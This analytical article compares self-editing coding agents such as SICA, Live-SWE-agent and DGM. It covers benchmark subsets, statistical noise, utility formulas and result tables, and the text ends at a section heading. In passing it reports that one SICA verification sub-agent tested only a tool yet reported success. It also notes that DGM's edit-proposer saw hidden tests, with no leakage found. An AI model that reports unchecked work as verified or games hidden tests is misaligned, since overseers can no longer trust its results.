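# Single-lineage self-editing coding agents: SICA, Live-SWE-agent and the comparison with archive-based systems

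## Self-editing coding agents and how their progress is scored

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. Given a code repository and a description of a bug, it reads files, runs commands, edits code, runs tests and eventually submits a fix. The model generates the text of each step. The ordinary code around it is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers, and consists of the prompts, the tools the model can call, any memory carried between steps, and the control logic that determines what happens next and when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of model and harness. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes this combination as A_t = (θ, Σ_t), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ_t is the harness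 after t rounds of editing. θ has no subscript because the model is frozen, so any improvement in the agent has to come from the harness.

Human engineers usually write the harness. In 2025 several research groups gave the job to the agent, because a harness is a code repository and coding agents already edit code repositories. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats self-improvement as one more coding task. The agent receives a feature request worded like any bug report, except that the repository to change is its own. DGM began with two tools, a command shell and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. The edits that led to its best version included two small changes that a human engineer could have made in an afternoon. One let the editor display a chosen range of lines. The other made the agent check whether its fix changed anything besides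 test files, and try again if it did not.

Self-editing is attractive because the gains might compound. An agent that becomes better at editing code should also become better at editing itself, and *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) gives this as the motive for building its system, SICA. A round is one cycle of editing the harness and, in most systems, scoring the result. An improvement curve plots the score against rounds. Strong compounding would make the curve steepen, but in practice it is expected to flatten at some point. The ceiling is the score after which further rounds bring no gain distinguishable from noise. It is hard to tell whether a system that follows a single line of descent reaches its ceiling sooner than one that keeps many versions to build on, partly because the systems differ in several ways at once and partly because the scores are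 rough.

The idea of a self-editing program is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. This condition excludes bad edits but also, as Schmidhuber acknowledged, every good edit whose value the machine cannot prove. For a program built around a language model, that means practically all good edits. Later systems relied on experiments instead of proofs. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) applied a code-improving program to itself and worked on algorithmic puzzles. Gödel Agent could alter small parts of its own logic while running, and its makers tested it on mathematics and language understanding. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed agent designs other agents, so it never gets better at designing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*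 removes the separation between the designing agent and the agent it designs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the resulting system, SICA, the first fully self-referential coding agent, meaning one that edits its own full codebase.

### Which version gets edited next

Suppose version A of an agent solves 40% of the benchmark tasks. It edits itself to produce version B, which solves 35%. The system must then choose which version to edit next.

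One option is to continue from B, the latest version. As a control, Zhang and colleagues built a variant of DGM that does this, except that it discards any version that can no longer edit code. ELITE, by Ren and colleagues, also carries a single current version forward, but it does not use benchmark scores and replaces the current version whenever a new one passes a set of mechanical checks. Another option is to go back to A, which has the best score so far. This is greedy selection, which SICA uses, defining "best" by a mixture of benchmark score, running time and cost.

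DGM stores every working version in an archive and picks the next parent at random, favoring versions that score well and have few working offspring. It could pick A, B or a version from forty rounds earlier. HGM, the system from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), also picks at random from an archive, but it weights each version by how that version and its descendants have scored.

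*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent write small scripts for its own use while it works on a task, such as a search tool or a reader for an obscure file format, and discard them when the task ends. This runtime self-editing produces no succession of versions, so there is no progress over rounds to plot. The only gain to measure is over the same agent without the tool-writing instructions.

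A lineage is a chain of versions in which each is an edit of the one before, and parent selection is the rule for choosing which version to edit next. A single-lineage system always continues from one version, either the latest or the best so far. An archive-based system may branch from any stored version, including weak ones. SICA also stores all its past versions with their results, and its agent reads through them for ideas before each edit, but it counts as a single-lineage system because it continues only from the best one.

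The case for greedy selection assumes, as DGM does, that a version that scores higher on coding tasks is a better coder and therefore better at editing itself. If that holds, editing a weaker version wastes money. Zhang and colleagues object that a greedy system can get stuck at a version that every small edit makes worse, even though a better one could be reached by first accepting a lower score. Two ancestors of their own best agent on SWE-bench, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and greedy selection would have built on neither. Wang and colleagues dispute the assumption itself, arguing that a version's own score does not reliably predict how good its descendants will be.

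Both objections are plausible, but the dips are weaker evidence than they appear. A version that scores a few points below its parent may be worse, or it may have had an unlucky run. Whether we can tell which depends on how many tasks each score is based on.

### The benchmarks

Nearly all the published curves use SWE-bench or a related benchmark. SWE-bench is a collection of real GitHub issues. For each task, the agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the repository from just before the issue was fixed. The agent changes the code, and then tests check whether the change works. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose tests pass.

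SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, all in Python. Human developers checked that each description gives enough information to solve the problem. The benchmark is so widely used that its tasks have probably appeared in models' training data, and it has become less useful as a result. The agent can write its own tests while it works, but it cannot see the hidden tests used for scoring. In DGM, however, a separate model reads the logs of failed tasks after each evaluation and proposes the next edit, and its prompt includes the hidden tests. An edit could in principle put answers into the harness, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

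SWE-bench Pro is harder. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Polyglot has tasks in six languages, most of which ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file. The developer of the coding agent Aider built it to evaluate that agent. The public Polyglot leaderboard gives an agent a second attempt after it has seen the test results, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow only one, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Researchers also use Polyglot to measure transfer, meaning how well an evolved harness performs on tasks or with models that played no part in its editing.

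### Subsets, and why they do not mix

Few of these studies run the full benchmarks, because doing so is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass over 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $350, or nearly $6 per task evaluation (one run of one version on one task). At that rate, scoring one version on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,900, and scoring all 80 versions made in a DGM run would cost more than $230,000. The actual run cost about $22,000.

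So each group picked a subset. Robeyns and colleagues used a fixed random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for SICA. Xia and colleagues drew their own random 50 for the experiments in which they remove parts of Live-SWE-agent. DGM tests new versions in stages. It uses ten tasks to check whether a version can still edit code, then 50 more, then another 140 if the version solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. As a result, the points on a single DGM curve are not all based on the same number of tasks. Wang and colleagues reused the 60 tasks from the first two stages as SWE-Verified-60, which has become the usual subset for comparing self-editing systems.

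The selection of tasks is narrow. Zhang and colleagues took the 50 second-stage tasks from a smaller version of the benchmark that its designer meant to be representative. But the published list of all 60 tasks covers only two projects, with 35 tasks from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The 140 extra tasks add one more project, the astronomy library Astropy, and 118 of them are also from Django.

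The choice of tasks can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. With GPT-5-mini as its model, Live-SWE-agent resolves 63.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified, 58.0% of its own random sample of 50 tasks and 65.0% of SWE-Verified-60. Comparing the 58.0% with another system's score on the full 500 tasks would therefore introduce a five-point error. The model matters at least as much. DGM's starting agent scored 20.0% in the original run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Wang and colleagues, who took their starting agent from DGM's published code, measured 40% on SWE-Verified-60 with GPT-5-mini doing the tasks. A comparison between harnesses therefore needs the same tasks and the same model on both sides.

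Plotting rounds on the horizontal axis can also mislead, because systems do different amounts of work per round. A round of SICA or DGM yields one new version, but a round of ELITE tries seven edits and then merges some of them. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every system the same budget of 800 task evaluations.

### How much noise a score carries

Suppose an agent would solve a proportion p of all the tasks in a benchmark, and it attempts n of them, drawn at random, once each. Its score will miss p by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

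SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p near 50%, where the error is largest, this gives the following.

| Task set | Tasks | Source | Standard error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's subset | 50 | random draw from SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points |
| Live-SWE-agent's subset | 50 | separate random draw from SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points |
| SWE-Verified-60 | 60 | Django and Sphinx tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 6.5 points |
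| DGM's largest stage | 200 | the 60 above, plus Django and Astropy | 3.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | full set | 2.2 points |

A score of 50% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 64%, using the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors either way. On SWE-Verified-60, each task is worth 1.7 points, so a gap of two or three tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

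The formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but those in SWE-Verified-60 were not. A score on those 60 tasks is therefore probably a less reliable estimate of performance on the full benchmark than 6.5 points suggests. The formula also overstates how much the score would vary if the agent ran again on the same 60 tasks, because tasks that it always solves or always fails add no variation. For SICA, the formula is only approximate. Its starting agent scores 17%, which no whole number of passes out of 50 can produce, so the marking cannot have been a single pass or fail per task.

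Noise also affects a curve differently depending on whether it shows the current score, which is the result of the version made in that round, or the best score so far. In rounds 4 to 8 of SICA's run, the current scores on the SWE-bench subset were 38%, 30%, 37%, 33% and 27%, which looks like a decline. The best score so far stayed at 38% over the same rounds, which looks like a ceiling, and then rose to 47% in round 9. The best score so far tends to rise even when no edit has helped, because a lucky score can raise it but an unlucky one can't lower it. Zhang and colleagues plot the best score so far together with a separate line for the ancestors of the final best version, and the two dips appear only on that second line.

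## SICA's run of fifteen rounds

Robeyns and colleagues presented SICA at a workshop at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. Over fifteen rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. However, SWE-bench results had only a small influence on which version SICA edited next.

### One round, step by step

In each round, the newest version of the agent, A_i, attempts every task in the benchmark set, and SICA stores the results in an archive. SICA then selects the version from A_0 to A_i with the highest utility, a single number that combines benchmark score, cost and speed. The selected version, A_î, reads the archive, picks one improvement and writes it into its own code, producing the next version, A_(i+1).

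A new version can enter the archive without outperforming its parent. Because SICA returns to its best version, a bad edit wastes little more than one round, whereas a system that always continues from its latest version carries the bad edit forward unless it repairs it.

Robeyns and colleagues print the trace of a typical edit. A sub-agent called the archive explorer compared past versions, looked at the tasks on which they had done best and worst, consulted a reasoning model twice, and recommended a tool for summarizing changes to files. A second sub-agent read the relevant code, wrote the tool and some tests, fixed the bugs that the tests exposed, and recorded the change in a log. A third sub-agent tried to check the work independently. It first ran the whole new agent on a test prompt, but the run failed after two minutes, so it tested only the tool and reported success. The edit took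 ten minutes and cost about $6.

Scoring was far more expensive. The average task cost about $2, so $7,000 would pay for roughly 3,400 task evaluations, or a little over 200 for each of the sixteen versions.

### The starting agent

Robeyns and colleagues call the starting agent sophisticated in their paper but minimal in the code's README (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*). Both descriptions are fair, because the agent was elaborately organized but had poor tools.

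SICA's main agent receives the task, looks at files and delegates the work to three sub-agents, one for coding, one for general problem solving and one for difficult reasoning. When a sub-agent finishes, it returns a summary and SICA discards the rest of its working text. This keeps the main agent's context manageable during self-edits, which can last an hour. The tools could open and close files, run shell commands and do arithmetic, but to change one line of a file, the agent had to rewrite the whole file.

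Another model, the overseer, runs alongside the others and checks every 30 seconds whether an agent is going in circles or has drifted from its task. It receives the tree of active sub-agents and a log of their actions. It can insert a message into an agent's context or, after at least one warning, cancel the agent. During self-editing, the overseer also watches for agents that try to test an edit by calling their own tools, which still run the old code. Its prompt instructs it to intervene at once and have the agent launch the new version separately or write a test script.

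Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its upgraded second version, powered most of the agents, and OpenAI's o3-mini powered the reasoning sub-agent.

### What SICA was maximizing

The utility of a version is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

where the score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per task. If a task runs past 300 seconds, SICA cancels it and halves its utility.

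Four benchmarks contributed to the score. Besides the SWE-bench subset, Robeyns and colleagues used 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, which resemble competitive programming problems, and two sets of tasks that they built from public repositories. In the file-editing tasks, the agent must change a file from one commit to match its state at the next commit, and its score depends on how close it gets. In the code-navigation tasks, the agent receives a symbol, such as a function name, and must give the exact location of its definition.

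Here is the formula for the starting agent and for version 14, which had the best SWE-bench score:

Round 0: 0.5 × 0.498 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.191) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.434) = 0.249 + 0.202 + 0.142 = 0.59

Round 14: 0.5 × 0.620 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.220) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.390) = 0.310 + 0.195 + 0.152 = 0.66

These are approximations from published averages. They weight the four benchmarks equally and ignore the penalty for timeouts, which the averages do not show.

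The SWE-bench score tripled, but utility moved by less than 0.07 because its scale is very compressed. An agent that gave up on every task immediately would cost nothing, take no time and score 0.50, not far below the starting agent. Ten points on SWE-bench add only about 0.0125 to utility. SICA could gain as much by finishing the average task 15 seconds sooner or making it 50 cents cheaper.

### The scores and the edits behind them

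The table below lists the results of all sixteen versions and the edit that produced each one. Robeyns and colleagues list no edit for round 15. The last column uses the same rough calculation as above.

| Round | Edit | SWE-bench | File editing | Symbol location | LiveCodeBench | Cost per task | Time per task | Rough utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting agent | 17% | 82% | 35% | 65% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.593 |
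| 1 | "smart" file editor | 14% | 87% | 32% | 62% | $1.71 | 124 s | 0.598 |
| 2 | quicker overwriting of files | 17% | 92% | 31% | 58% | $2.45 | 151 s | 0.560 |
| 3 | diff-based editing | 22% | 82% | 33% | 64% | $1.84 | 127 s | 0.600 |
| 4 | simpler tests for the diff checker | 38% | 88% | 31% | 54% | $2.70 | 148 s | 0.573 |
| 5 | code summarizer | 30% | 89% | 31% | 59% | $2.17 | 135 s | 0.595 |
| 6 | clean-up of editor inputs | 37% | 96% | 31% | 64% | $2.21 | 134 s | 0.618 |
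| 7 | verification of file edits | 33% | 92% | 35% | 58% | $2.15 | 135 s | 0.606 |
| 8 | shorter diff output | 27% | 93% | 33% | 64% | $2.03 | 129 s | 0.613 |
| 9 | symbol locator | 47% | 88% | 40% | 61% | $2.03 | 126 s | 0.639 |
| 10 | routing of file-editing tasks | 46% | 87% | 41% | 66% | $1.77 | 107 s | 0.667 |
| 11 | special handling of large files | 44% | 89% | 43% | 70% | $2.25 | 130 s | 0.643 |
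| 12 | hybrid symbol locator | 44% | 91% | 38% | 64% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.670 |
| 13 | context-sensitive shortening of diffs | 27% | 86% | 40% | 61% | $1.66 | 113 s | 0.632 |
| 14 | faster parsing in the hybrid locator | 53% | 94% | 34% | 67% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.657 |
| 15 | not listed | 51% | 91% | 40% | 71% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.678 |

Because SICA always edits the version with the highest utility, the last column suggests a line of descent for the final version: 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15. The SWE-bench scores along this line are 17%, 14%, 22%, 37%, 47%, 46%, 44% and 51%, a much smoother series than the series for all versions.

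Versions 4 and 14 are missing from this line. Version 4 raised the SWE-bench score from 22% to 38%, the best so far, but it was slower and more expensive than version 3 and did worse on LiveCodeBench, so SICA probably went back to version 3. Version 14 set the 53% record, but SICA seems to have chosen version 12 instead, which scored 44% and was cheaper and faster.

This reconstruction is fairly reliable for version 4, which still scores below version 3 without the two home-made benchmarks, when only SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench count. It is less certain for version 14, which scores within 0.004 of versions 10 and 12 on that basis. Some of the other margins are also tiny, and timeouts could have decided which version scored higher.

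SICA selected greedily for utility, but it accepted three dips in its SWE-bench score, from 17% to 14% and later from 47% to 46% and 44%. If the reconstruction is roughly right, it accepted them because those versions did better on other measures, which complicates the usual objection that a greedy system can never accept a temporary dip. The SWE-bench curve from this run is therefore a poor guide to how a greedy search for SWE-bench performance would behave.

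The edits explain some of the jumps better than others. In rounds 1 to 3, SICA added its most obvious missing feature, a way to change part of a file by specifying a range or a diff (a list of the lines to add and remove). Its file-editing score rose to 92%, then fell back to 82%, while its SWE-bench score hardly moved. The SWE-bench score jumped to 38% in round 4, when the listed edit simplified the tests for SICA's own diff checker. That edit seems unlikely to have helped SICA fix bugs in projects like Django. The jump was more likely due to luck, perhaps along with some delayed benefit from the new editing tools.

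Round 9 is more convincing. SICA built a symbol locator that parses Python code into a syntax tree and finds definitions there, whereas a plain text search would also return every other mention of the name. The symbol location score rose from 33% to 40%, and the SWE-bench score from 27% to 47%. Both gains lasted through the next three rounds, apart from a small drop in symbol location in round 12. The SWE-bench gain was only 10 points over the likely parent, version 6, but the edit is clearly relevant to the task, since fixing a bug usually begins with finding the right function. Robeyns and colleagues note that the locator may have benefited from their benchmarks being mostly in Python. They attribute the generally low symbol location scores to poor data, because some of the target symbols belong to external libraries that were not installed.

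The drop to 27% in round 13 followed an edit meant to save tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) by showing less of the code around each change. Seeing less code could plausibly hurt a bug-fixing agent, but the drop could also be due to chance. SICA made several edits to save tokens, but token use per task rose from 240,000 to 300,000 over the run. Costs still fell slightly, partly because a larger share of the text was cached, which made it cheaper to process.

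### What the 17% and the 53% measure

The starting score of 17% is one of nine odd-numbered SWE-bench percentages in the table, none of which can be a plain count of passes out of 50, since that would always give an even percentage. Robeyns and colleagues do not explain how they computed the scores. Half credit for some tasks, two attempts per task, or a different number of crashed tasks in each round would all fit. The utility formula does halve the value of tasks that time out, but the paper applies that rule to utility and not to the benchmark score. Dropping the same few broken tasks from every round would not fit, because no total between 41 and 49 tasks can produce 14%, 17% and 22% after rounding. The scoring method matters when comparing SICA with other systems, because with partial credit its percentages would not be resolve rates.

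SICA's starting agent, at 17%, scored far below what its model could do. Anthropic, which makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with the same upgraded model and a deliberately simple harness consisting of a prompt, a command shell and a file editor. The editor replaced one exact string with another, which Anthropic's engineers had found to be the most reliable of several methods. SICA's starting agent rewrote whole files, which must have been part of the reason for the gap. The five-minute limit probably contributed too, since Anthropic let its agent continue until it finished or ran out of context, and many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns.

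Most of SICA's improvement, then, only brought it up to the level of a simple hand-written harness. SICA was tested on 50 tasks, so its 53% is indistinguishable from the harness's 49%. It did reach that score by editing itself, under a tight time limit and with some help from o3-mini. But it started so low that many easy gains were available, so its rapid improvement is little guide to how well the same procedure would work from a good starting point.

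### Mathematics and science questions

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA again on two different benchmarks that left much less room for improvement: AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With its reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. The starting agent, which used o3-mini as its reasoning sub-agent, averaged 76% across the two, worse than o3-mini alone.

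SICA added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several components for verifying answers, but the average barely improved. The traces showed that in many runs the main agent passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent and used little of the rest of the harness. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions hurt performance, because a reasoning model has already learned in training how to work through a problem, and a harness that imposes crude reasoning steps may interrupt it. They suggest training models together with the harness.

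I find this a useful warning about ceilings.

Scores can stop improving because the harness can add little to what the model already does, and in that case no rule for choosing parent agents would make much difference.

### One run, shaped by its early edits

The to-do list in SICA's README includes reducing the variance between self-improvement runs, and notes that early features often influence later ones. The edits in this run support that, since ten of the fourteen concern file editing and three concern the symbol locator. SICA built a "smart" editor in round 1 and spent much of the run refining it. Each new version could read about the earlier work in the archive before choosing its own improvement.

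The benchmarks may be equally responsible. Two of the four directly tested file editing and symbol location, so an agent reviewing its worst results would keep finding reasons to work on those skills. A single run is not enough to separate the two explanations.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) identifies a related weakness of this kind of iterative revision: the quality of future edits depends on the quality of the current agent. A poor early choice can lower the scores and also worsen the edits that follow.

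Later evidence from a different kind of system suggests how large such effects can be. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports three runs each of agents that improve by accumulating a memory over a series of tasks. The variance between runs was higher than for the same agent without memory in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those it was more than 50% higher. Small random differences early on compounded until the runs had substantially different memories. SICA rewrites code instead of collecting notes, so these figures do not carry over directly, but it also builds each step on the results of earlier ones. Robeyns and colleagues published only one run on SWE-bench, so it is unknown how far from 53% a second run would have peaked if its first few edits had been different.

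## Live-SWE-agent's trials of tools written during a task

In SICA, a poor edit in round 1 can affect every later round. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so a poor tool cannot affect later tasks. It also needs no costly run of editing and scoring before use.

### A few paragraphs added to a prompt

Live-SWE-agent is built on mini-SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. At each step, the model writes a short explanation and exactly one command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. This continues until the model submits its changes or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3 in model fees. Each command runs in a new subshell, so changes to the directory or settings don't carry over to the next step. Files stay on disk, so the agent can save a script and run it in any later step.

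Xia and colleagues changed only the text that the model reads. They added a section to the initial prompt that explains how to write, save and run a Python script as a tool. Under these instructions, tools should print informative messages and can serve any purpose, however narrow. They also added a reminder after each command's output for the model to review its work and decide whether a tool would help, with a note that it shouldn't rule out a tool just because bash can do the same job. When the output is too long to show in full, the model instead gets a warning that suggests a narrower command or a tool for viewing fewer lines.

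The initial prompt also includes an instruction for the model to make at least a simple editing tool. DGM and SICA both improved their file editors early on, after scoring and studying earlier versions of themselves. In Live-SWE-agent, the researchers supplied the idea of starting with an editor.

Live-SWE-agent only adds new scripts alongside its existing code, and it keeps the same command loop, prompt and model throughout. SICA and DGM can rewrite their whole codebase. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent could also revise its prompt and workflow while it runs, but they tested only tool writing.

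### An editor and a file reader

Suppose the agent uses sed, the usual bash command for such edits, to replace a line of code but slightly misremembers the spacing. The command finds no match and leaves the file unchanged, but it prints no warning and returns a success code. The agent may then run its tests, see them fail, and conclude that its theory of the bug is wrong. One of the editors the agent wrote for itself can replace, insert or delete text, and it reports whether a replacement worked, so the agent can correct a failed edit immediately.

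The second example comes from Open Library, a project for cataloging books. Its test cases include files in MARC, a format for library records, and some are binary files that ordinary text commands can't display properly. The agent wrote a script that prints a MARC file's fields in readable form, which let it inspect the test cases and check possible fixes. Xia and colleagues use this example to explain that the agent doesn't write all its tools at the start because the need for some, like the MARC reader, only becomes clear partway through the task.

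Most of the tools are more ordinary. When Xia and colleagues sorted the scripts by name and compared their contents, they found large clusters of editors, file viewers and search tools, with many small variations. One search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the code around each match and stops after 20 matches. Bash can do the same, but only with a long command that the model has to get right each time. The agent also wrote specialized tools for SWE-bench Pro tasks, including a script that finds definitions and references in Go code. It used this script to solve a task that the best earlier system had failed.

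Because nothing carries over, the agent starts its 500th task with the same prompt and no more tools than its first, and the order of the tasks doesn't matter. Xia and colleagues measured an average of 3.3 tools per task on a sample. At that rate, one pass over SWE-bench Verified would produce about 1,600 scripts, and the agent would write an editor repeatedly. The researchers suggest saving useful tools for later tasks but did not try it.

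### Gains on the full benchmark and on 50 tasks

Xia and colleagues ran Live-SWE-agent once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and compared its scores with published scores for plain mini-SWE-agent using the same models. They also tested several models with and without tool writing on their random sample of 50 tasks. They later announced that Live-SWE-agent had scored 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. The plain agent scored 76.8% with that model on the official bash-only leaderboard, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

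| Model | Plain, 500 tasks | With tool writing, 500 tasks | Change | Plain, 50 tasks | With tool writing, 50 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | – | – | – | 44% | 14% | −30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +3.2 | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | +3.4 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | +4.8 | 62% | 76% | +14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +3.2 | – | – | – |
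| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 79.2% | +2.4 | – | – | – |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing tools during a task raised the solve rate by 14 points on the 50-task sample (7 more tasks solved) and by 4.8 points on the full 500-task benchmark (24 more). If the sample figures come from the same runs as the full benchmark, the agent solved only 17 more of the other 450 tasks, a gain of 3.8 points.

Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The 50-task results fit that claim well. The gain rose steadily from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points, while two earlier Sonnet models gained 4 and 6. On all 500 tasks, the pattern mostly disappears. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro both gained 3.2 points, although their baseline scores are more than 14 points apart, and Opus 4.5, the strongest of the five models, gained the least.

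GPT-5 nano's drop from 22 solved tasks to 7 is much harder to attribute to chance. Xia and colleagues read its attempts and found that the model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. So a model needs a certain level of ability before the instructions stop doing harm, but above that level there is little sign that more ability brings larger gains.

The gains on 500 tasks are also too small to be convincing individually. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3 points, or somewhat less here because both agents attempted the same tasks. Five gains in the same direction are better evidence, provided the plain scores are a fair baseline.

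That is open to question, because Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs every model on plain mini-SWE-agent, lists GPT-5 at 69.0%, 4 points above the baseline that Xia and colleagues used and slightly above their 68.4% with tool writing. Gemini 3 Pro's plain score is also higher there, at 76.4%, which would cut its gain to 1 point, but Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.0%, slightly below the original baseline. Vals AI sets the maximum output length as high as each model allows and otherwise keeps the provider's defaults, so its scores aren't necessarily a better baseline. Still, the 4-point gap between two GPT-5 runs of nominally the same plain agent is larger than most of the gains in the table.

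Having the agent write its own tools added little to the cost. The average cost per task rose from $0.04 to $0.05 with GPT-5 mini and from $0.56 to $0.68 with Sonnet 4.5, and fell from $0.28 to $0.27 with GPT-5. For Sonnet 4.5, the increase adds up to about $60 over the whole benchmark.

On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% of the public tasks at $0.73 each, which Xia and colleagues described as the best result reported at the time. The previous best, SWE-agent with the same model, had solved 43.6%. SWE-agent is related to mini-SWE-agent but larger, with nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools for viewing and editing files. The 2.2-point difference is within the noise, but matching a much larger harness with a few paragraphs of prompt is still a good result. The comparison does not show how much the tool writing contributed, because it left out plain mini-SWE-agent.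 A smaller test on 50 tasks in other programming languages did include the plain agent, which solved 40% to Live-SWE-agent's 46%, a difference of three tasks.

### Tools or reminders

The reminders seem to matter more than the invitation to write tools. On the 50-task sample, Xia and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt section alone and then with the reminders added.

| Version | Resolve rate | Tasks solved | Tools per task |
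|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mini-SWE-agent | 62% | 31 | 0 |
| Prompt section only | 64% | 32 | 2.92 |
| Prompt section and reminders | 76% | 38 | 3.28 |

With the prompt section alone, the agent wrote almost three tools per task and solved one more task than the plain agent. Adding the reminders produced only about one extra tool for every three tasks, yet the agent solved six more tasks. Xia and colleagues explain that the reminders lead the agent to design tools suited to the particular issue. This is possible, since one MARC reader may help more than several generic editors. But the reminders also make the model review its work at every step, which could help even if it never wrote a tool. The experiment did not include a version with reminders to reflect that left out any mention of tools, which would have separated the two effects. With 50 tasks and one run per version, some of the improvement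 may also be luck.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, offer some evidence against the idea that reflection alone explains Live-SWE-agent's results. They gave bash-only agents a scratchpad for recording their reasoning, or a tool for tracking hypotheses about the bug, and found that neither changed the agents' behavior much. However, those agents could choose when to use the tools, whereas Live-SWE-agent's reminder appears without the model requesting it.

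### Tests with newer models

The original experiments used models from 2025. Two groups have since compared plain mini-SWE-agent with Live-SWE-agent on newer models, using both as baselines for their own systems. The groups had an interest in beating both agents, but little reason to favor one over the other.

*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for specifying agent workflows and tests it against the plain agent and Live-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With Opus 4.5, the paper reports 76.8% for the plain agent and 78.0% for Live-SWE-agent. Its note on the 78.0% figure doesn't make clear whether this is the score from its own reproduction or the average of that score and the published 79.2%. If it is the average, the reproduction scored 76.8%, the same as the plain agent. With Opus 4.6, the plain agent scored 75.6% and Live-SWE-agent scored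 71.2%.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *SWE-Doctor*, with five models on the 436 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Plain, Verified | With tool writing, Verified | Change | Plain, Pro | With tool writing, Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | −4.3 | 55.1% | 57.9% | +2.8 |
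| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0 | 44.9% | 40.2% | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | +0.7 | 45.8% | 51.4% | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | −3.0 | 57.9% | 52.3% | −5.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | −2.8 | 48.6% | 55.1% | +6.5 |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | −1.9 | 50.5% | 51.4% | +0.9 |

The SWE-bench Verified results are more informative than those from SWE-bench Pro because they cover more tasks. Pooled over the five models, the difference has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so a drop of 1.9 points could be chance. But such a drop would be very unlikely if the true effect were a gain of 3 or 4 points, like those in the original study. On SWE-bench Pro, the individual changes are larger and go in both directions, as expected from single runs on 107 tasks.

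Guo and colleagues also ran each agent five times on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks with GPT-5.4 mini. Live-SWE-agent averaged 45.2% and the plain agent 42.4%, which is mild evidence of a gain on those tasks. But in a separate single-run test on 50 tasks with the same model, the plain agent scored 44% and Live-SWE-agent 40%. On 50 Go tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the plain agent solved one more task than Live-SWE-agent.

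Live-SWE-agent's clearest advantage in these newer tests is its lower cost. On SWE-bench Pro, it averaged $0.40 per task, compared with $0.52 for the plain agent, and resolved about the same share of tasks. Scripts may account for some of the saving, since one script can replace several commands. Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they had agents write Python code at every step instead of issuing separate tool calls. These agents solved about as many tasks as bash-only agents, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens.

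### Why the gain may have faded

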